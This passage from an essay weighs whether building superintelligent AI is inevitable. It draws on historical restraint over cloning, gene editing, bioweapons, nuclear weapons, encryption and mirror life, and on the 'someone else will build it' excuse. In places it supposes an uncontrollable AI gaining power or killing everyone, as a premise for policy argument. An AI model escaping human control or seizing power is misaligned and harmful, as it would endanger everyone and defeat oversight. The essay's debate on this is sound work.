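Luke Drago replied to the Mechanize essay within weeks in *Technocalvinism*. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before anyone is born who will go to heaven. Drago accepts that inventions depend on earlier ones, but denies that societies at a similar level must all invent the same things.

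Drago's best example is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues include among the things that distant civilisations developed independently. The peoples of ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The Maya built a nearly straight road more than sixty miles long but had no carts to run on it. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals. Drago isn't persuaded, because people can push wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He adds that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states, and that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

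A determinist can answer that these societies only needed more time, and that cars are now common in Mexico City. Drago calls this unfalsifiable, because if every missing technology counts as "not yet", no historical evidence could prove the thesis wrong. He also points out that spreading a technology is different from inventing it. Wheeled transport reached Mexico because people elsewhere already had it, so its arrival is not evidence that the Aztecs would have developed it on their own.

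Drago is right about convergence, but the wheel arrived with conquerors, which should worry anyone who hopes to refrain from building a technology. Even if a society goes without a useful technology for centuries, outsiders who have it can still take the choice away.

Convergence has almost no bearing on whether deliberate prohibition can work. Farmers in Mexico and Spain irrigated their fields because crops need water. They had no reason to fear that irrigation would kill everyone, and neither society's rulers proposed to the other that both give it up. Only cases in which people feared a technology and tried to stop it are evidence of how well such efforts work. The Mechanize essay has only a handful of these, the bans near its end, and they provide much less evidence than all the parallel inventions of history.

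### Competition and the open door

Dafoe argues that societies end up with similar technologies because of military and economic competition, which is a better explanation than convergence. Historians who reject determinism often say that technology opens a door but doesn't force anyone to go through it. Dafoe replies that competition "forces us through".

Many groups can ignore a new technology until one group adopts it and becomes richer or better armed. The others then have to copy that group or lose resources to it, whatever they think of the technology. Over several generations, the groups that adopt useful technologies come to dominate, even if few of their members wanted the result. In his thesis, Dafoe described layers of such selection. Local tastes decide small matters, economic and military competition limits what local tastes can sustain, and the natural environment limits everything,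 because a society that defeats all its neighbours may still ruin the land it lives on.

This helps explain why scholars disagree so much. Those who study a single invention closely find people with ideas and interests making decisions, while those who study centuries find trends that nobody seems to have chosen. Dafoe imagines scientists who explain waves by the wind and thrown stones, and who laugh at a colleague who says the Moon affects the height of the sea. The colleague is right, though he can't yet explain how.

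Dafoe's main historical case is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa shoguns brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, and Japan went without firearms for roughly two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived from America with steamships and cannon, and promised to come back with more. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Japan had made a real choice, but it lasted only as long as better-armed foreigners left the country alone.

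Japan's restraint ended, though, because a rival, the United States, had not refrained. Dafoe's mechanism works only if some group goes first. It explains well why one country might be unable to refrain alone, as Shulman feared about an American pause. If all the countries capable of building superintelligence refrained together, none would have the advantage that Perry had over Japan. They would still have to detect and deter cheating, and competition would give each of them a motive to cheat.

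Competition also rewards only technologies that give an advantage, as guns did by giving their owners power over other people. A superintelligence that nobody can control would give its owners no such power, so if premise 1 is true, competition gives no reason to build one. The determinist's best answer is that each more capable model may bring money and military strength until people lose control, and nobody knows when that would happen. Competition could therefore lead developers to build an uncontrollable system that none of them wanted.

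Selection cannot correct a mistake that leaves no survivors, but people can try to foresee one. Dafoe mentions aircraft designers, who test wings in a wind tunnel instead of learning from repeated crashes. AI developers have no test nearly as reliable for superintelligence, which is a reason to be cautious but also to expect disagreement about how much caution is enough.

### Whether people can steer towards something else

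Even if people can't stop AI, they may be able to influence what kind they get. Drago thinks they can, though he has a commercial interest because his company, Workshop Labs, is building AI to work on behalf of individual people. He cites wind and solar power, which governments and investors supported for years before those technologies could compete with fossil fuels, and the Moon landings, which came long before ordinary economic incentives would have produced them.

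Dafoe is more doubtful. He argues that to steer technology, someone has to see two workable paths before either has won in the market, and then predict where each leads. Anyone who could spot the paths that early could make a fortune from it. He concedes there are good examples, at least in principle, such as inventing the seat belt before the car. But he thinks many claims about lost alternatives, such as early electric cars, exaggerate how practical those alternatives were.

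The Moon landings show that governments can speed up a technology, but not that they can hold one back. Solar power is a closer precedent, but solar panels produce the same electricity as coal plants, whereas an AI that still needs a human worker doesn't offer an employer what full automation would. Such an AI may therefore need protection for much longer than solar power did.

Drago's most telling example is AI itself. Google published the design behind modern language models when it could have kept it secret. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, funded by donors who did not expect a return. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI forward by decades. Dafoe's account of windows suggests a smaller effect, since cheap computing would soon have tempted someone else to develop it. On either view, people's decisions sped up general AI, so other decisions could presumably delay it.

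### The very long run

A determinist can accept that the timing of technological developments is unpredictable and still hold that their eventual outcome is fixed. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) compares this to predicting a traveller's progress. It may be hard to predict where she will be an hour after setting out, but easy to predict that she will have arrived after five hours.

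His version of the idea, which he calls the technological completion conjecture, is that if scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding and politics may change the order in which these capabilities arrive. But as instruments and knowledge improve, even a neglected technology comes to need only a tiny effort to develop.

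Bostrom gives two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to reach. Or people might be able to develop a technology and never do so, even though research continues. Permanent refraining would be a case of the second. So the conjecture can't count as evidence that refraining must fail, because it is true only if refraining does fail. Bostrom's point about neglected technologies does count against a permanent ban. Other technologies keep improving, so breaking the ban gets easier every decade, as Yudkowsky also argued.

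The condition that research continues also matters. On 26 September 1983 Soviet warning systems reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, a nuclear war might have followed and ended advanced research for a very long time. Petrov's decision did not change which technologies are possible or the order in which they become easy, as a determinist can reply. But the determinist's thesis then holds only if civilisation survives, which has sometimes depended on what a few people decided.

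Bostrom also notes that people may obtain a capability and never use it. This is less reassuring for superintelligence than for most weapons, because a laboratory has to run its superintelligence to find out whether it works, whereas a state can keep a bomb unused in a silo.

In 2025 Richard Sutton presented a four-step argument for inevitability to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
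2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton infers that power will pass to AI, or to people augmented by AI, and he allows that this could go well or badly. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument, but still wanted to change the course of AI, as far as possible, so that it would be good for people. Sutton has a stake in the matter. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he co-founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

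The few companies or governments that matter could agree about one technology without a consensus on how to run the world, even though nobody speaks for humanity. The claim that researchers will understand intelligence is plausible and by itself harmless, since nobody has to build everything they understand.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that people won't stop at human-level AI, which is what is in dispute. Sutton might defend the claim by saying that because nobody is in charge, somebody will always carry on. That would be convincing if thousands of groups could each do the work, but it is less convincing while progress costs hundreds of billions of dollars, as Borretti says it does.

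Clever people don't hold most of the power today, so the link between intelligence and power is looser than Sutton suggests. He could fairly answer that the gap between superintelligence and people would be far greater than the gap between any two people. His conclusion would also hold if people used AI to improve their own minds and remained in charge, just as it would if machines replaced everyone.

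Jan Kulveit objects to the Mechanize essay that humanity isn't a very coordinated agent now but could become one, and that a civilisation acting intentionally could choose which technologies to develop. His objection also applies to Sutton. If the very long run gives humanity enough time to build every possible machine, it may also give humanity enough time to build institutions that can forbid one. The determinist's best reply is that the machines may arrive before those institutions do.

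### What a yearly chance adds up to

Borretti complains that the word "inevitable" sets no time limit, and almost anything will happen eventually. Death is inevitable in this sense, but that is no reason to die now. He proposes adding a number of years to the word, so that a technology is "10-inevitable" if it is bound to arrive within ten years.

Suppose that every year, if nobody has built superintelligence already, there is the same chance *p* that somebody will. The chance that nobody has built it after *n* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The median wait is the number of years it takes for this to fall to one half.

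| | 10% chance each year | 1% chance each year |
|---|---|---|
| Built within 10 years | 65% | 10% |
| Built within 30 years | 96% | 26% |
| Built within 100 years | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| Built within 500 years | More than 99.9% | 99% |
| Median wait | About 7 years | About 69 years |

If the yearly chance of superintelligence is 10%, a child born today would probably see it before starting secondary school. If it is 1%, she would have about an even chance of reaching 69 without seeing it. Both columns approach certainty, so a determinist could call superintelligence inevitable in either, but reducing the yearly chance from 10% to 1% delays the median arrival by about six decades. Researchers could use that time to work on safety, and governments could use it to prepare.

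Whether someone eventually builds such AI depends on how the yearly chance changes. If it started at 1% and halved every decade because treaties and inspections kept improving, the chance that anyone ever built it would be only about 18%. If it doubled every decade because chips and software kept getting cheaper, the median wait would be about 30 years, compared with 69 years at a constant 1%. Bostrom's reasoning suggests that the chance would rise, so a permanent ban would have to get stricter fast enough to offset the increase.

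For now, a few organisations largely determine the chance that such AI is built in any given year. Borretti asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" and counts only two companies at the frontier, both in the same city. That leaves out Google DeepMind and the Chinese developers, but the number is still small if they are included. A determinist would answer that the industry is concentrated because the work is still expensive, and that cheaper hardware will bring in more competitors. If so, refraining will get harder each year.

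*Water Above the Ocean*, written by a self-described technodeterminist, uses the Mechanize founders' own metaphor of water running downhill against them. Water tends to run downhill, but some of it sits in mountain lakes, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. Similarly, the Amish still live much as they choose. The paper also argues that the route to an inevitable outcome matters. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia gained independence slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

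The Amish are a weak example, because they live in a country whose army uses the technology they refuse. The point about routes is much stronger, and it doesn't require believing that humanity can hold out forever. The essay raises concern about the children who would die if medical advances were delayed, and it opposes stopping AI work only in America. But people who speed up AI leave society less time to adapt, and they should defend that as a choice rather than pose as "innocent agents of gravity".

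### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

Robert Merton, who counted the simultaneous discoveries, also coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". In his example, a rumour that a healthy bank is about to fail leads depositors to rush to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail.

Forecasts about AI could work in a similar way. Borretti describes how people react once they take superintelligence for granted. An executive decides that the company must build it first, a security official decides that the country must beat China, and a safety researcher works frantically on making it safe but never considers trying to stop it. The executive and the official raise the yearly chance that superintelligence is built, and the researcher doesn't try to lower it. If that chance rises from 1% to 10%, superintelligence will probably arrive within a decade, and the forecasters will feel that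 they were right.

Engineers matter especially, because few people can do the most advanced work. Drago notes that one researcher turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta. An engineer with doubts about automating everyone's job is easier to hire if refusing seems pointless, which is why Drago calls inevitability a recruiting tactic. The public may also give up. Taylor Dotson (2015) examined how social processes lead people to see certain technologies as unavoidable, and connected that belief with less democratic control over them. Laurin's experiments suggest that people who feel sure a change is coming may start to like it.

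Drago thinks Mechanize's recruiting also undermines its claim of inevitability, since nobody needs to work for something that will happen regardless. He compares its founders to Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet urging people to start one. This is a little unfair, because a person can be certain that something will happen and still work to make it happen sooner. But in that case the timing depends on how many people work on it, which is all that people who want a delay need to be true.

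Dafoe offers a better defence of gloomy forecasts. He argues that people who want to change history need an accurate idea of what they can change, or they will spend their effort where the system will cancel it out. If competition does make a halt hopeless, campaigners who insist otherwise are drawing money and talent away from safety work that might help.

A forecast can come true partly because people believe it. A depositor who expects a run on the bank is often right, and she would be foolish to be the only one who leaves her savings there. She would be better off if everyone left their money in, but leaving hers in makes sense only if she believes the others will do the same.

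## Technologies that were held back and technologies that were not

Barnett and colleagues claim that bans fail, based on about half a dozen examples. Other researchers have collected far more cases and reached more hopeful conclusions, but the strength of this evidence depends partly on how they chose the cases.

### How to count things nobody built

A technology can go undeveloped even when nobody is holding it back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but Grace points out that nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. The delay is some evidence that economic incentives are weaker than determinists suppose, but it doesn't show that anyone could have held penicillin back on purpose.

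AI Impacts, the research group Grace co-founded, therefore uses a narrow definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where someone passed up a technology they could have expected to gain a lot from because they were concerned about harm that would not directly affect them. This definition fits AI developers who don't believe in the danger or who expect other people to bear it. It excludes anyone who holds back for fear of being killed by their own invention.

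The legal scholar Matthijs Maas uses broader criteria in *Paths Untaken* (2022), published on the legal site Verfassungsblog. He includes delays and abandoned projects, whatever the motive. His longlist has about 160 candidates, many of which he says need much more investigation.

Technologies that were never built leave few records. The hydrogen bomb is well known, but a weapon that a committee turned down may appear only in a footnote, or nowhere if the proposal was secret. Historians who do find it may assume it would never have worked. Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens for these two reasons.

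The people who compile such lists introduce a bias in the other direction. AI Impacts found its candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picked promising ones to study. That is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but not how often it succeeds, because nobody searched as hard for failures. Barnett and his co-founders, who sell automation, mostly list failures of restraint. Nobody knows how many tempting and dangerous technologies there have been, so we can learn more from these cases about what helps restraint than about how likely it is to succeed.

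### What the collections contain

Some of Maas's cases have little to do with caution. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Electric cars sold as well as petrol cars in America in the 1900s, and Maas attributes their decline to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine. The poor range of early batteries is at least as good an explanation.

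Maas's military cases are more relevant. Edward Teller, who helped to invent the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it never got past the design stage. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", radioactive material for scattering over an enemy. But officials sometimes held back because they thought a weapon would cost too much or wouldn't work, and sometimes because they were fighting one another over budgets. Maas finds genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only a few cases. He still concludes that states have shown more restraint than you would expect from their interests alone.

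AI Impacts has fewer cases but studied them more closely. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated three, and *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people gave up:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
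| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened them |
| Challenge trials, which test vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards had more to fear from approving a bad trial than from blocking a good one |

In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts concludes that social norms, especially those backed by enforceable rules, can hold back even very valuable technologies. For example, a drug company that defied regulators by infecting volunteers might not have survived the scandal. Scientists have particular influence while a field is young, and a taboo they have kept for decades can collapse when one respected person ignores it. Most climate researchers avoided geoengineering until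 the editor of a leading journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold.

The group acknowledges that the main weakness of its evidence is that nobody knows who could have collected these sums. People breathe cleaner air when a nuclear plant replaces a coal plant, but the nuclear plant's owner can't charge them for it. Pfizer might have earned little more by selling its vaccine two months earlier. A trillion dollars in benefits spread across the whole world may not tempt any one company much.

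### Clones and edited babies

Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and people soon began to worry about human clones. The temptations were real but modest. A couple might want a child genetically related to one of them, and a dictator might want copies of his best soldiers. Many governments banned human cloning, scientists treated it as disgraceful, and the UN General Assembly made a nonbinding call for a ban in 2005. Thirty years after Dolly, there is still no confirmed case of a cloned human, although Lovely wrote in the Guardian in 2025 that human cloning had been technically possible for over a decade.

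Heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways that its descendants inherit, is more tempting. Parents would pay to spare a child a disease, and some would pay for a taller or smarter one. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited DNA was born later. Other scientists condemned He, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

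He Jiankui needed only a small team to create gene-edited babies, and the authorities punished him after the births. But other researchers didn't rush to follow him. Governments were still tightening the rules in July 2026, when Japan's parliament passed a law to prevent the birth of edited babies (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'*, 2026). He showed that one determined researcher can break the norm against editing babies, but it is still in place eight years after his announcement.

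### Weapons that states renounced, hid or kept

Germ weapons gave states a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, making or storing the weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own work, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the government blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

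The convention provides for no routine inspections, so a government that meant to cheat had little to fear from signing. Even so, Heninger (2023), in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, points out that no country openly has a biological weapons programme. After half a century the treaty has clearly changed what governments will admit to, and probably what most of them do. The materials remain hard to police. The United States has a new policy for screening orders of synthetic DNA, but it covers only federally funded science, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

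Restraint over nuclear weapons failed at the start. Physicists around Leo Szilard kept some of their findings out of the journals so that German scientists couldn't use them, but they were trying to win a race, and the United States went on to build the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews scholarship on the post-war plans for an international body that would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Great powers discussed such plans seriously, but none of the plans succeeded. One lesson scholars draw is that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

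Nuclear weapons then spread less than many people expected. By Maas's count, states started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and dropped most of them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Heninger put the number of nuclear-armed countries at about ten in 2023, far fewer than could have had the bomb, and noted that the most powerful nuclear explosion ever took place in 1961. He gave test bans some of the credit. These gains are not secure. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

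### Encryption

In the early 1990s the US government wanted to stop strong encryption from spreading, because it would let criminals and foreign governments keep their messages secret. It classed encryption software as a munition, which made exporting it without a licence a crime. It also promoted the Clipper Chip, a device that would encrypt telephone calls but let the authorities listen in. Businesses needed encryption to take payments online, and programmers could send it abroad in seconds. According to Barnett and colleagues, the effort collapsed within five years. In 2026 billions of people use strong encryption whenever they send a message or check a bank balance.

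This is a weak test of premise 3. The American government never gave up encryption and tried only to keep other people from having it. Britain, another example in the Mechanize essay, likewise tried to keep its industrial machinery from foreigners in the early nineteenth century. Catholic monarchs who licensed printing presses were trying to control what other people printed. These failures show that it is hard to withhold a useful technology from people who want it. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when the people who could build a technology are themselves afraid of it.

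### Mirror life

Mirror life is the closest precedent for choosing not to build superintelligence, because scientists called for restraint before anyone had made a mirror organism. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses only one form of each of its main building blocks, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria might be unable to infect it, and the immune systems of people, animals and crops might fail to stop it, so it could spread almost unchecked.

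A letter in the journal *Science* gave an early warning about mirror life in 1992 (Smith, *Opening remarks*, 2025). It had little visible effect on funding. The European Union, the United States and China all paid for mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019 (BBC Science Focus, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026). In December 2024, 38 scientists raised the alarm (CNRS Le journal, *Alerte à la biologie miroir*). Some of them had worked towards mirror life themselves and decided against it (The Biologist, *Danger in the mirror*).

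The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* quotes a call for a moratorium on creating mirror life until there was "compelling evidence for reassurance". Those who made the call expected a moratorium to hinder useful research very little. Two American funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have refused to pay for work on creating mirror life, and a UNESCO committee has recommended a global moratorium, ECOticias reports. In 2026 the White House barred federal funding for the research. Researchers who break the new policy can lose their existing funding and any chance of new federal life-science grants for up to five years, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). At that point no government had banned the research by law, and the American rules could apply to private laboratories only if Congress agreed.

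Nobody is known to be building a mirror organism now. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra et al., 2026) estimates that it may become possible in 10 to 30 years. So far, then, the scientists have given up a distant prospect, which is much easier than giving up something they could almost build. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisers warned that further progress could make the work cheaper and simpler, allowing a wider range of people to attempt it.

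The hard decisions are about which steps toward a dangerous technology to allow. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine a cell uses to make proteins, could help manufacture drugs but would also bring a mirror bacterium closer. Scientists disagree about whether to make one. Sebastian Oehm, who runs a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that the line shouldn't be drawn just short of the final bad outcome, because then even a small breach would put the world at risk. AI developers who can't predict what their next model will do have the same reason to stop early.

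Not everyone agrees there is a danger. The chemist David Perrin thinks the immune system might cope, several common antibiotics should still work, and chemists could make mirror versions of others. Scientists are studying these questions without building the organism. The moratorium didn't require everyone to agree, but those who doubted the danger also lost almost nothing because of it.

Governments have acted early against a few other inventions, including blinding lasers. In 1995, states agreed to a protocol that bans using these weapons or transferring them to others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the protocol as a precedent for preventing the development of a dangerous technology. But the protocol doesn't ban developing the lasers, and armies had other ways to disable an enemy, so it is a weaker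 precedent than it looks.

### Testing the rule about substitutes

Most of the six cases fit the Mechanize essay's rule that bans hold only when a technology has a good substitute or pays off slowly. Clones and edited children take decades to grow up, and most couples who carry a genetic disease can avoid passing it on by screening embryos. Mirror molecules provide nearly all the benefits that mirror bacteria would. Encryption and the atomic bomb were both developed, and neither had a good substitute.

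Having a good substitute, such as nuclear weapons, doesn't fully explain which countries held back from building biological weapons. The Soviet Union built them despite having thousands of nuclear warheads, and many countries that had neither nuclear weapons nor a powerful ally did not.

The nuclear programmes that states abandoned also fit the rule poorly. The rule holds for the world as a whole, because some states did build the bomb. But the bomb offered Sweden and South Africa much the same military advantage as it offered other states, and both abandoned their programmes. A defender of the rule can answer that American protection was a substitute for many countries, and that South Africa's enemies were disappearing. Both answers are reasonable, but they rely on a loose meaning of "substitute". If anything that made restraint easier counts as a substitute, no case could count against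 the rule.

Geoengineering is the best counterexample. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would cool the planet within months or years. AI Impacts puts the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, perhaps a thousandth of the benefit. Cutting emissions to get the same result is far slower and more expensive. Several countries could afford to do geoengineering alone, but none has. A country that did would gain no advantage over its rivals, because they would get the same cooling, and they might blame it for the next drought.

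That suggests a better version of the rule: people find restraint hardest when whoever goes first gains at the expense of those who wait. The cases support this fairly well. In none of them did every capable group give up a technology that promised its owner a quick and decisive lead over everyone else. But there is also no case in which a technology promised such a lead and most of the people able to build it believed it would probably kill them. Premise 1 describes that situation, so the rule can't settle what would happen in it.

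### How AI compares

| Feature | Past cases | AI in 2026 | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Small for clones and mirror bacteria, large for encryption | Very large, and available long before superintelligence | Harder |
| Military use | Decisive for the bomb, hoped for with germs | Large | Harder |
| Capable builders | Few for the first bombs, thousands for encryption | A few companies in two countries | Easier, for now |
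| Visibility of the inputs | High for nuclear fuel, low for germs and software | High for chips and data centres, low for ideas and copied models | Mixed |
| Agreement on the danger | Wide but incomplete for mirror life | Wide among the public, poor among experts and builders | Mixed |
| Harm to the builder | Severe for mirror life, slight for encryption | Severe if people lose control, slight if machines only take jobs | Easier, if builders believe it |

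Profit is the main difference between AI and the technologies that people held back. Maas observes that states found it easier to drop projects that were far from completion, uncertain to succeed and useless until finished. A half-built nuclear aircraft earns nothing, whereas every improved chatbot brings in subscribers who help pay for the next one. Rivals' spending also makes it harder to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that, shortly after the Statement on Superintelligence came out, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. An American think tank then cited the plan as a reason for the United States not to stop alone.

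The best reason to hope that AI can be held back is that only a few firms make advanced chips. Heninger points out that governments can pursue researchers who move abroad, just as the United States tried the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried, who had moved his business to the Bahamas. Heninger also expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a long pause, because money and talented people would go elsewhere. If he is right, a limit on chips would need tightening less often than Yudkowsky's argument about software implies.

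Inspectors would still have a harder job than they do with reactors. AI Impacts points out that the construction of a nuclear power plant soon becomes obvious, but a data centre training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine. A finished model is also a file, so once someone leaks or publishes it, governments would face much the same problem as they did with encryption. Heninger thinks it is easier to stop people inventing a technology than to stop an existing one from spreading, and this is truer of AI than of almost any technology that needs a factory.

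A technology should be easier to stop if it would harm the people building it. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that people who call the AI race unstoppable overlook that whoever wins it dies too. Mirror life gives some support to the idea that such a danger deters builders. The immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, one of the scientists who raised the alarm, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that an escape could devastate the whole world, and that everyone needed to agree on how to proceed. But those scientists had little to gain by carrying on, whereas AI developers have a great deal to gain and many of them doubt that they would die. Developers also have no such personal reason to stop when the harm is the loss of other people's jobs.

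AI is also an older field than geoengineering and mirror biology were when scientists turned against them. Thousands of researchers have built careers on it, and people use it every day, so a taboo on the whole subject is no longer possible. A taboo on superintelligence alone might be possible, but people would have to agree on where ordinary AI ends.

Earlier technologies also differ from superintelligent AI in how many failures the world could survive. Two badly run nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a rule that prevents most of them prevents most of the danger. By that standard, limiting nuclear weapons to about ten countries was a success, and He Jiankui's experiment was a scandal that affected three children. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, a ban only as effective as the limits on nuclear weapons or embryo editing would not be enough.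 AI Impacts raises this objection to its own hopeful examples. A permanent ban would need a better record than any in this section, except perhaps those for cloning and mirror life, which there was little temptation to pursue.

### Decades and centuries

There is much stronger evidence that a technology can be delayed than that it can be stopped for good, and a delay has to last only until people have made good use of the time. In 1973 American officials expected nuclear power to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. Its share has been about 20% since the late 1980s, because stricter regulation made new plants too expensive to build. Heninger uses this example to answer writers, including Barnett, who fear that stopping AI for good would require a worldwide police state. He points out that an ordinary regulator stalled nuclear power in America while the rest of the economy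 kept growing. According to Heninger, even Barnett has argued that existing institutions might manage a fifty-year pause in AI, and that only a far longer one, such as a thousand years, would need drastic measures.

Delays often end in rules rather than a ban. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms because they feared creating a dangerous microbe. At a 1975 meeting in Asilomar, California, they agreed to resume under strict conditions. Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* describes airlocks for the riskiest work and microbes weakened so they would die outside the laboratory. Sharpe and Aguirre want something close to this for AI. But the biologists had a fairly good idea of how to make their experiments safe, and nobody yet has equally trusted precautions for superintelligence.

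Most of the global pauses that Heninger found have lasted about fifty years, but many are still going on, so fifty years isn't a natural limit. The pause on human cloning can't have lasted longer than thirty years, because the technique is only that old. With technologies this recent, there is hardly any historical evidence about whether people can hold one back permanently. The closest case is Japan, which had few guns for two centuries until a better-armed country arrived.

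Heninger thinks an institution lasts for centuries only if each generation persuades the next to keep it. If a ban on superintelligence had a 95% chance of surviving each handover between generations, and a handover happened every 25 years, the ban would have about a 90% chance of lasting fifty years and about a 13% chance of lasting a thousand.

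## "If we do not build it, someone else will"

The scientists who turned against mirror life held back together. A single AI company, or one engineer inside it, faces a lonelier choice, because its rivals will probably carry on regardless. People in this position often say that if they don't build superintelligence, someone else will. They may mean either of two things. The plain excuse runs like this:

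1. If I refrain, others will build the same thing at about the same time, with the same results.
2. An act that leaves nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been is not wrong.
3. So it is not wrong for me to build it.

The stronger claim is that my building it makes things better, because I am more careful than whoever would take my place. If that is true, a company might have a duty to build it, whereas someone who offers the excuse claims only that building it is permissible.

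The excuse depends on replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same thing if a given person or company did not. It works best when the replacement would be exact. But in that case the stronger claim, that a careful company improves the outcome by taking part, fails because the company changes nothing. A company can still consistently believe that without it, superintelligence would arrive at about the same time but in a more dangerous form, which is roughly Anthropic's position.

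### Making no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, which later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He imagined a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover worried that the same excuse would permit working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber, since somebody can always be found to do those jobs too.

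Some people say instead that their own contribution is too small to matter. Glover answered them with a story about a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, and every bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that if a hundred such acts add up to a noticeable harm, each person has caused a hundredth of it.

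The same reasoning applies to small increases in risk. With eight billion people alive, adding one percentage point of extinction risk adds 80 million expected deaths. If a thousand engineers contribute equally to that increase, each adds 80,000 expected deaths, even though nobody could detect one engineer's share.

The bandits have no substitutes, though. If another bandit were waiting to replace anyone who stayed at home, the villagers would lose their beans anyway. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) addressed such cases by imagining two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither makes the man worse off than he would otherwise have been, so by step 2 neither does wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself.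 The people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

Suppose each of five companies would build the same lethal AI if the other four stopped. Only all five together could have prevented the disaster, so none of them is innocent. That is enough to reject step 2, but it doesn't show that one company would improve anything by leaving while the other four stay.

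Glover, who judged acts mainly by their consequences, looked for effects that the excuse leaves out. A scientist who turns down the job can look for more useful research. Colleagues who respect him may think less of weapons work, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. One refusal may also encourage others. Glover called this a spiral and compared it to a run on a currency, in which each sale lowers confidence and prompts more sales. He admitted that it is hard to predict where a spiral will start.

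Glover also admitted that these effects don't always settle whether someone should refuse. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do little good by refusing. He contrasted such people with Bertrand Russell, whose refusal would have made news. Most AI engineers are closer to the obscure scientist, but a leading AI company is in Russell's position, because governments, investors and rivals would notice if it stopped.

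### George and the keener chemist

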